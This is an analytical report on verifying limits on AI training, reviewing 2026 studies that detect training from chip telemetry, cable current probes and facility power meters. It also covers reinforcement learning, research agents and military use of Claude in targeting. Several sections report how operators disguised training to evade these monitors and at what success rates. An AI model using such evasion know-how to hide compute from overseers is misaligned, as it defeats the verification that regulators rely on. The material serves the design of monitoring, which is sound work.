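Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI depends partly on the claim that permitted and forbidden computing look the same to anyone who cannot inspect the code. They had no chip measurements to check this against. In 2026 researchers published three studies that test part of the claim by checking whether an outsider can tell when chips are training a model. One used readings that chips report about themselves, another used a sensor clamped round a chip's power cable, and the third used a simulated meter on the power supply to a whole data centre.

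All three experiments are about recognising AI training, not its purpose, so they are relevant to a limit on large training runs but barely relevant to a ban on military AI.

### What training does to a chip's power draw

A chip draws the most power when its arithmetic units are multiplying large blocks of numbers, and less when they are waiting for data from memory or other chips. Training and inference go through these states in different orders and spend different lengths of time in each.

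Training on a text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training includes a backward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) call this a fundamental constraint because an operator can shift the energy use around or train less, but cannot avoid it. They are right, but a verifier cannot distinguish training from a larger amount of inference by total energy or total FLOP alone. Most of the evidence has to come from how the power changes over time.

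Training includes a parameter update, which inference does not, and this update changes the chip's current in a recognisable way. Suppose a model has 14 billion parameters. For each one, the chip reads the parameter, its gradient and two running averages that common training methods keep, then writes back new values for all but the gradient. At 2 bytes per number, that is 14 bytes per parameter, or 196 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H200 chip can move about 4.8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so the update takes at least 41 milliseconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only a few. The arithmetic units are mostly idle while the data moves, so the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update distinguishes training more than any other feature does.

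A third difference appears when many chips train one model together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, describes how the chips all compute at once, drawing a lot of power, and then all exchange results at once, drawing much less. This cycle repeats with every training step, often about once a second. Because the chips are synchronised, their swings in power add up. If each of 10,000 chips draws 300 watts less while exchanging results, the site's demand drops by 3 megawatts. If the chips fluctuated by 300 watts independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically vary by only about 30 kilowatts (300 watts times the square root of 10,000).

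Power engineers knew about the rhythm of power use in AI training before anyone proposed using it for verification, because it strains their equipment. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of chips can power up and down together within milliseconds. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create similar patterns.

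The rhythm also reaches the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, the main electricity utility in Virginia, which contained a cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first took it for a stability problem in the grid, then traced it to the data centres' workload. This is good evidence that a meter far from the chips can pick up such a cycle, but weaker evidence that training can be recognised this way, because the measurements came without a record of which jobs the chips were running.

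### Readings from the chip itself

Researchers had shown several years earlier that simple readings reveal a lot about what a chip is doing. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university computing cluster and invited others to identify the jobs from it, to help computing centres schedule work efficiently. The data included about a minute of seven readings from each graphics chip, such as power, temperature and memory use.

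The best program in the challenge named the right type of neural network, out of 26, about 93% of the time when it had readings from the middle of a job. With readings from the first minute, the best result was about 83%, probably because loading data looks similar whatever the network. All the labelled jobs were training, so the challenge could not show whether training looks different from inference.

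Rahman and Tajdari tested that difference. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else.

The researchers collected nine kinds of telemetry (readings a chip reports about itself) once a second: how busy its processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip down. They contain none of the model's parameters or training data, but the MIT results suggest they can still reveal something about the work the chip is doing.

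The researchers cut the recordings into windows, mostly of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 quantities for each one, such as the average power, its variability and how strongly it repeated after a few seconds. They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the results of several hundred decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the quantities. The program correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs that were not used to fit it. It caught 98.90% of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

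The program remained accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, it was right at least 99% of the time. Unfamiliar software was somewhat harder: an early version averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads it had not encountered. A verifier would therefore need examples from a wide range of software more than from every kind of chip. Some variety in chips still matters, since programs trained on data from a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

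One part of the study supports the claim that training and benign work look alike. The researchers calculated arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, for 286 non-training workloads on an H100 chip. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt came especially close because the chip processes all the words in parallel, as it does in training. A verifier who knew only the arithmetic intensity would raise false alarms on much ordinary inference. The program could separate the two activities because it followed the readings over time instead of relying on a snapshot.

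Results were more mixed when the training was disguised. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise and tested the program on each family after it had learned from the others. It was right about 92% of the time on average. It detected 43% and 87% of the training in the two families whose designers knew how the program worked, and 59% in one family designed without that knowledge. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected all the training disguised that way. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because large training runs always use many chips, but none of the experiments used more than eight.

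All these rates assume that the operator cannot forge the readings. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. The chip's readings are therefore fairly accurate when nobody interferes with them, but the owner of a data centre controls the software that passes them on. A verifier would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that the monitoring program is the right one. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result turns the problem into one of hardware security, which they did not try to solve.

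Their collection of ordinary work also left out running a model for many customers at once, which takes up much of a large commercial data centre's time. Nobody knows yet whether the 3.06% false-alarm rate would be higher or lower in such a data centre.

### A sensor on the power cable

A verifier who owns the sensor doesn't have to trust measurements reported by the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe, a flexible coil that picks up changes in the magnetic field around a wire, to the cable supplying power to a single H200. They sampled the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings, called traces.

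The 930 ordinary traces covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, from sorting numbers to doing nothing. Each model had ten traces of inference and ten of each of three forms of training. Each non-AI activity also had ten traces. A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models it had not learned from. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

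The very fast sampling was unnecessary. Nearly all the useful information lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy stayed above 92% when the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. This fits the timing of a training step, whose phases last tens or hundreds of milliseconds. A cheaper instrument could therefore work nearly as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested whether a program that had learned from three of the disguises could recognise the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the four disguises. For the other, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the language model, but at least 98% with an added rule that searched for the dip from the parameter update. In the examples they measured, disguise slowed training by 28–69%, so someone hiding a run in one of these ways would need considerably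 more chips or time.

The main weakness is that all the recordings came from one chip. Another H200 might behave slightly differently, and another company's chip very differently. The probe also requires physical access to the cable, so monitoring a large site would take thousands of probes and probably inspectors on the premises. However, the operator could not simply report false readings.

Another limitation is that all the inference traces showed models reading prompts rather than writing answers. A model reading a prompt processes many tokens at once and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas a model writing an answer produces one token at a time for each user and spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Reading is the harder test because it resembles training more closely, but a verifier can't assume that a program will classify writing correctly if it was never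 given examples of it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives some reason to worry that programs for detecting training will misclassify unfamiliar work. Kimpson took two programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on new recordings from an H200. The program that had learned only from ordinary traces misclassified 2.4% of prompt reading as training, while the one that had also learned from disguised training misclassified all of it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kimpson used a much smaller language model and a slower recording rate. Still, a verifier who installed the second program to catch more cheating would have continuously accused an honest operator, and the original test results contained no sign of this problem.

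### A meter for the whole building

Monitoring would be much less intrusive if it needed only a single meter on a building's power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method to detect the rhythm in power use that chips share during a large training run. They tested it on simulated data because power measurements from real facilities are proprietary.

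The rhythm of training is not perfectly regular. Each training step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so an overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A program that searches for a steady rhythm loses the signal once the rhythm drifts, so the researchers borrowed a technique that sonar operators use to follow the sound of a moving vessel.

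The method works on five minutes of readings at a time:

- It cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
- For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
- It then searches for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ].

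Here N is the number of frames, and k_j is the number of the path's frequency in frame j, counting up from the lowest. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the typical power in the same frame. The second sum penalises every change of frequency. A training run scores high because its rhythm changes gradually. Inference for many users also makes the power fluctuate, but no single frequency stays strong for long. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

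The researchers set the alarm so that 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run would trigger it. The method detected every training run when the rhythm was steady, and 96% when it drifted more than a real run probably would. A simpler search for a fixed beat detected 98% with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

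Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew the method and tried to defeat it. The most effective attempt went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But large training runs last for weeks, so the verifier can combine evidence from many periods. For each period, the researchers calculated p, the chance that a site without a large training run would score at least as high, and gave the period a weight of 1/(2√p). They multiplied the weights and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A period with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five such periods in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A period with p = 0.64 has a weight of about 0.6, which lowers the product.

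Over a full day, this test detected 87% of 200 simulated runs that used the most effective concealment, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Longer monitoring would hardly raise the detection rate, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up at all. In a small real experiment, this concealment required 93% more computing to train a model equally well. That model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase could be quite different for a large one.

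These percentages depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training half comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and is based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference half themselves from what is known about how companies serve models, but did not check it against a real data centre. This is the more serious gap, because the false-alarm rate depends on how honest sites behave. They tried to be cautious by making the simulated inference fluctuate strongly. Even so, the results are best read as a prediction that someone should now test by metering a cooperative data centre.

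### Ordinary loads that look like training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that do not train a model. Three were repetitive jobs: a loop of non-AI calculations, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches up and down. The other two performed most or all of a training step but left the model unchanged. One stopped after calculating gradients, and the other completed the step and discarded the result. The researchers tested three methods that had perfectly separated training from inference in the basic simulated data. Each method labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

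This is partly because they made three of the five loads by modifying the simulated training signal or reusing it unchanged, so the test doesn't show how often such loads occur. But the problem isn't limited to simulations. A power meter measures only power, so no program can use its readings to distinguish two activities that draw power in the same pattern. A faster meter would not solve this for the discarded step, because the chip performs the update before discarding it.

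Companies sometimes set aside a group of servers just to read prompts, or run a model overnight on a large batch of test questions, and either kind of honest work could produce such a regular cycle. The hardware can produce one too. On a real A100 chip, the researchers measured a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second caused by the chip's own power management. In a large data centre, these fluctuations should mostly cancel out because the chips' controllers don't act in unison. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of false signals from their own instruments. A verifier could make a similar list for each site, but would need access to study the equipment.

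Conversely, a training site may lack the rhythmic power swings even if its operator isn't trying to hide anything. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that one operator completely removed the swings from a large training cluster to protect the grid and its own equipment. Some utilities now require operators to limit them. Southern Company, in the south-eastern United States, limits slow power swings to 10 megawatts where a facility connects to the grid, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A 100-megawatt site whose demand dropped by 30% at every training step would probably exceed that limit. As such rules spread, a meter at the site boundary will become less useful, and verifiers will have to place meters closer to the chips.

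The distinction between training and inference may also weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that their signatures could converge, and some important workloads already mix the two.

### How many alarms would be right

Rahman and Tajdari report that when their program flagged training, it was correct 97.39% of the time. A real verifier should expect a much lower figure, because more than half of the test windows in the study contained training, whereas forbidden training would presumably be rare in a monitored data centre.

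Suppose a verifier examines 100,000 windows and 1% of them contain forbidden training. The program catches 98.90% of those 1,000 windows, which gives 989 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 99,000, which gives 3,029 false ones. Only 989 of the 4,018 flags are correct, or about one in four. In general, if p is the share of windows with forbidden training, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

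pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

The same program gives very different results depending on p:

| Windows with forbidden training | Flags that are correct | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31 |

The number of false alarms also depends on how many tests are run. An annual plutonium balance with a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm every 20 years on average. Testing 10,000 chips in 30-second windows means 28.8 million tests a day. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an honest operator would trigger about 880,000 false alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could follow up.

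A verifier could respond only when two windows in a row are flagged. If errors were independent, this would raise the share of correct flags in the 1% case from 25% to 91%. But errors probably aren't independent, because an ordinary job that resembles training in one window will usually resemble it in the next, just as a badly calibrated tank at a reprocessing plant gives measurements that are off in the same direction every week.

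A verifier needs to know the false-alarm rate for a whole site over a day or a month. Of the three studies, only the one on facility power reports something close to this. If 1% of site-days involved concealed training, its 87% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean that about nine in ten flags were correct. An honest site would trigger a false alarm roughly once every three years, which inspectors could manage. However, this is also the only one of the three studies whose figures rest entirely on simulation.

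Chip-level monitoring might work equally well if the verifier ignored isolated flags and looked for thousands of chips that appear to be training at once, since a large run needs that many. The arithmetic seems promising to me, but nobody has tested this approach at that scale.

### Checking declared work instead

A verifier can also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether the chip is training. Kimpson's study, published in November 2026, takes this approach. Its program learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of forbidden activity.

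Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing text and standing idle. On the test day, a detection program caught all 188 periods of undeclared training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for almost all of those hours, which makes the low false-alarm rate less impressive. It wrote text for only about half an hour, and although the program raised no false alarms in that time, the test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour during text writing.

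The program also raises an alarm for innocent work that nobody has declared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI calculations, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. It is then up to the operator to explain the work, as with "purposes unknown" in nuclear safeguards. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish a violation.

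This method requires someone to record every kind of permitted work in advance. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged all of it. In a separate check using recordings from a single day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of text writing on other days. A commercial data centre serves many models and often changes its software, so the verifier might have to keep returning to make new recordings.

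The verifier must also be sure that the recordings contain only the declared work, because faulty recordings can cause the program to miss undeclared work without anyone noticing. The same problem arises with nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference object, or template, but first they have to establish that the template is a real warhead. For chips, a partial remedy is to run known training from time to time and check that the alarm goes off.

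None of these methods measures how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether power readings can, using measurements on A100 chips. Operations vary in how much energy they use, so the same reading can mean a few operations that use a lot or many that use little. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. A meter might therefore help a verifier show that a company is training a model, but not how large the run is. The limit on hidden work fell to about 6% of capacity only when the researchers assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work and hold the operator to several further restrictions.

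## Reinforcement learning and AI research agents: work that is neither plainly training nor plainly use

A treaty that restricts training but permits inference would need a reliable way to tell them apart. It would also rest on the assumption that AI becomes more capable mainly through training, which no sensor can check. That assumption was fairly safe when developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which most of the time goes to inference, and they get better results from finished models by running them for longer.

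### How reinforcement learning works

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, which is called pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a cycle of three phases that developers repeat many times. If the task is mathematics, the cycle runs as follows:

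- Generation: the model receives a batch of problems and writes answers, which is ordinary inference. A typical batch for a model with 32 billion parameters is about 8,000 answers.
- Scoring: a program compares each answer with the known solution, or another model rates it. This takes very little time.
- Update: the chips run the answers back through the model, calculate gradients and change the parameters so that good answers become more likely.

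A simple version of the update gives each answer a weight. If r is an answer's score and r̄ is the average score for all the attempts at the same problem, the loss is

L = −Σ (r − r̄) log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25. Reducing the loss makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

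The updated model then generates a new batch of answers, because each update changes the model and its old answers soon go out of date. Pre-training, by contrast, uses a fixed collection of text.

### How much of the time goes on generation

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each cycle's time. The length of the answers explains much of the difference. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

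RL sometimes spends less time generating answers than updating the model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports on RL for two models that reason in Cantonese. In a low-compute first stage, the larger model spent 23% of the time generating and 41% updating. In the second stage, its answers grew longer, and generation took 87% of a typical cycle.

These are shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, so if the update uses every answer once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. Generation takes so long because the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

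Chips also sit idle while others finish generating answers. In one cycle that *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes, 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish its share could be idle for about 76% of the generation phase. An RL run would therefore count as mostly parameter updates under a treaty that measured FLOP, but as mostly inference under one that measured chip-hours.

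### What a verifier's records would show

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a cycle in which generation took 133.6 seconds, about 72% of the total, and the update took 31.4 seconds. The whole cycle therefore lasted about 186 seconds, with the remaining 21 seconds spent on other steps, such as recalculating the probabilities of the answers.

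Suppose 10,000 chips repeat this cycle for two weeks, using 3.36 million chip-hours. A monitoring program that labelled each second correctly would record about 17% of the time, or 570,000 chip-hours, as training. Almost all the chip-hours of a pre-training run of the same length on the same chips would count as training. If longer answers raised generation to 95% of the time, the recorded training would fall below 170,000 chip-hours, although the developer would still be running one RL project on all 10,000 chips.

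This undercount would occur even if the operator were honest and the program made no mistakes, because it comes from adding up seconds when the rule applies to runs. A treaty could avoid it by counting the whole cycle as training, but the verifier would then need to know that the generation and the update were part of the same cycle.

The power record would change too. If, for illustration, a chip draws 600 watts during the update and an average of 350 watts the rest of the time, its average over the whole cycle is about 390 watts, much closer to the level for inference than to the level for the update. But all 10,000 chips would switch together, so the site's demand would rise by 2.5 megawatts for about half a minute in every three. A verifier could look for this conspicuous pattern in a record lasting several hours. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate it, and it is much slower than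 the roughly one cycle a second that they designed their facility meter to follow.

### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also separate generation from training entirely. To make synthetic data, one model generates text such as worked solutions or practice conversations, and the developer discards the poor examples and trains another model on the rest. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces the examples and a smaller "student" learns to imitate it. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained several smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its R1 model.

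Running the teacher can take more computation than training the student. If a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, that takes about 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third as much. The chips running the teacher are doing ordinary inference, and the training might happen months later in another building. A sensor can't show what someone will later do with the text. Counting the teacher's work towards the student's total under a treaty would require records of where training data came from, like the records that follow nuclear material from one plant to another.

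### Longer reasoning at run time

Some inference may matter even if nobody trains on its output. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, did better the longer it worked. An answer with 50,000 tokens of working takes about 100 times as much computing as one with 500, using the same parameters. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this extra working can add "genuinely new capabilities" without a new training run.

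A finished AI model can become more useful when its owner has more chips, so a limit on the size of training runs sets no firm limit on what the resulting models can do. Nuclear material is only loosely comparable, because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4% does not become more useful in a bomb when its owner has more electricity.

### Agents that do AI research

The hardest case for a verifier is probably inference that helps develop the next model. AI companies now run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by writing code, starting programs and reading the results. OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how much of its research agents do.

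The later set is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help along the way, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

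These estimates come from everyday work rather than a fixed test, and the task lengths are guesses at how long a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains that for the earlier estimates, an AI program read the records of agents' work and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the doubling since March may partly reflect better choices by people. The agents often needed help with harder work. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

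OpenAI's figures for the amount of agent work are less open to interpretation. In October the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* calculates the growth rate in its title from the same kind of spending data. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of quality, though, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. None of these figures is in chip-hours, the unit a verifier would need.

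Some evidence suggests that the agents matter for progress. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights into pre-training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

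A sensor can't distinguish an AI agent improving a training method from the same model repairing a bank's software on the same chips an hour later, because in both cases the model is reading and writing text. A verifier could tell the two apart by reading the agent's instructions and code, but that could reveal the AI company's research plans, which are among its most valuable secrets. Verifiers would also have to judge the purpose of the computing, which a limit on training runs was supposed to make unnecessary.

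### What the detection studies covered

The experiments on recognising training provide little evidence about most of this work. Rahman and Tajdari did not include RL among their categories of training run, which were supervised training, two ways of spreading training over several chips, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, and disguised training. Some of the disguised runs mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference, and the program still recognised most of the training, so mixing in inference does not necessarily prevent detection. But RL mixes the two in a different pattern and for ordinary engineering reasons, and the program could do better or worse on it.

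Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings don't include text generation, which takes up most of an RL cycle. Their best clue to training, the dip in current at each parameter update, should still appear in RL because the update works in much the same way, but it would be present for less of the time.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre running one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. They acknowledge that a real treaty might permit fine-tuning, or training below a threshold, and that their meter would pick up the rhythm of this work too. The meter could not easily show which job a rhythm came from or how large that job was. RL would pose the same problem if a treaty allowed a certain amount of it.

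Kimpson's alternative, learning what declared work looks like, might suit RL better because an operator could declare the whole cycle and let the verifier record it. But the declared work in Kimpson's experiment included no RL.

The studies give run-time reasoning some coverage, because Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. Their program was meant to label such work as inference, which is correct but doesn't help someone worried about the amount of reasoning. These studies also did not try to separate research agents from other inference, and there is no obvious physical reason for the two to differ in power or temperature.

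### Whether a large training run is still a useful warning

Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term because a large run is "a reasonably visible industrial event". It needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before anyone has a finished model to use or copy. RL doesn't remove that advantage, because chips that update a model together still have to exchange gradients, and every chip that generates answers needs the new parameters after each update.

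A verifier can make use of that traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips so that text can pass easily but the much larger flow of training data between chips cannot. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 8,000 answers averaging 3,700 tokens come to roughly 120 megabytes of text. The parameters, at 2 bytes each, come to 64 gigabytes, over 500 times as much. So even when a large RL project spends most of its time generating answers, its network traffic differs from that of a chatbot service.

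So far, research agents haven't removed the advantage either. When an agent finds a better training method, someone still has to train a model with it. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's supply of chips had also grown. More research by agents may therefore give a verifier more training to observe.

The opposing argument is that a visible run reveals less and less about what a developer can do. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pre-training, but noted in 2024 that an agreement might later have to cover inference or training after pre-training. In the Cantonese project, the second RL stage used 1,697 chip-hours, while continued pre-training and all the other fine-tuning together used 327. These figures exclude the original pre-training of the models the team started from, which would have been vastly larger.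 But they show that once a strong model exists, a developer may devote most of its further computing to work that consists largely of generation.

Better methods also weaken the warning. Daley points out that they change how much capability a given amount of computing yields, so a run that complied with a threshold could produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent. If research agents speed up the discovery of such methods, permitted inference would steadily weaken the limit on training. Regulators would have to lower the threshold over time and would need to know how fast. That may be difficult, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

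Both arguments can be right. Large training runs are detectable because they need many connected chips, but limiting them offers less protection as inference becomes more important. On the evidence from late 2026, a limit would still constrain a developer who wanted to train a much larger model from scratch, but it would constrain one who already had a strong model and enough chips to run thousands of copies far less.

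A limit on training would also leave those chips free for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to RL on them fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that computing under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A company that reached a treaty's limit on training would presumably also redirect its chips, and research agents would be an attractive use for them.

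Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a system that would cover any use of thousands of chips for several months, including running a model for large numbers of users, so it would not depend on the line between training and inference. The system would establish which models, data and code those chips had used, and inspectors could then apply whatever tests a treaty required. In principle, they could identify a large deployment of research agents, but they would need to examine the agents' work without exposing it, and much of the technology for that does not yet exist.

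## Commercial AI models in military systems: the same model for both uses

A verifier who knew which model a data centre was running would still have to find out what people were using it for. Several news organisations reported that in 2026 the US military used a commercial language model to help choose targets in Iran. Months later, the head of the company that made the model did not know what part it had played in a strike that killed about 120 children.

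### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the US military. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence so that officers can find and rank targets. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, to American defence and intelligence agencies inside a Palantir system cleared for secret data.

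The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to figures that Vision of Humanity attributes to Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East.

Most of what outsiders know about Claude's part comes from anonymous sources. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) carried the Washington Post's account, which OODA Loop says relied on three people familiar with the system. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post and Guardian reports, the Post said the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that Palantir's software also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street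 Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Maven also contains other software, so it is hard to tell from these accounts which of its outputs came from Claude.

In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed the use of a "variety of advanced AI tools", which could include Claude. Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson writes that the military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that replacing it would take months.

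On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports cite US officials who confirmed American involvement, and they blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

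Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that this use of Claude had not broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Iran has accused the United States of using Palantir's software and Claude in its military operations (International Business Times, 2026, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*).

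The military presumably keeps logs of officers' queries to Maven and its responses, so someone with access to them could probably find out what Claude did. The uncertainty comes from secrecy rather than any physical limit, but a foreign inspector would face the same secrecy and would start with less access than Anthropic had.

### What an inspector could have seen

Training a general-purpose model produces one set of parameters, which both an insurance company and an air force can use. An inspector at the cluster where Anthropic trained Claude would have measured the same power draw, network traffic and chip-hours even if the Pentagon had never become a customer.

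Extra training for a military customer might have left a trace. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when given classified material. If Maven used one of these, an inspector could in principle have found the extra training and read the data. But extra training can be very small compared with the original training run, and a government is unlikely to show a foreign inspector data that reflects how its intelligence agencies work.

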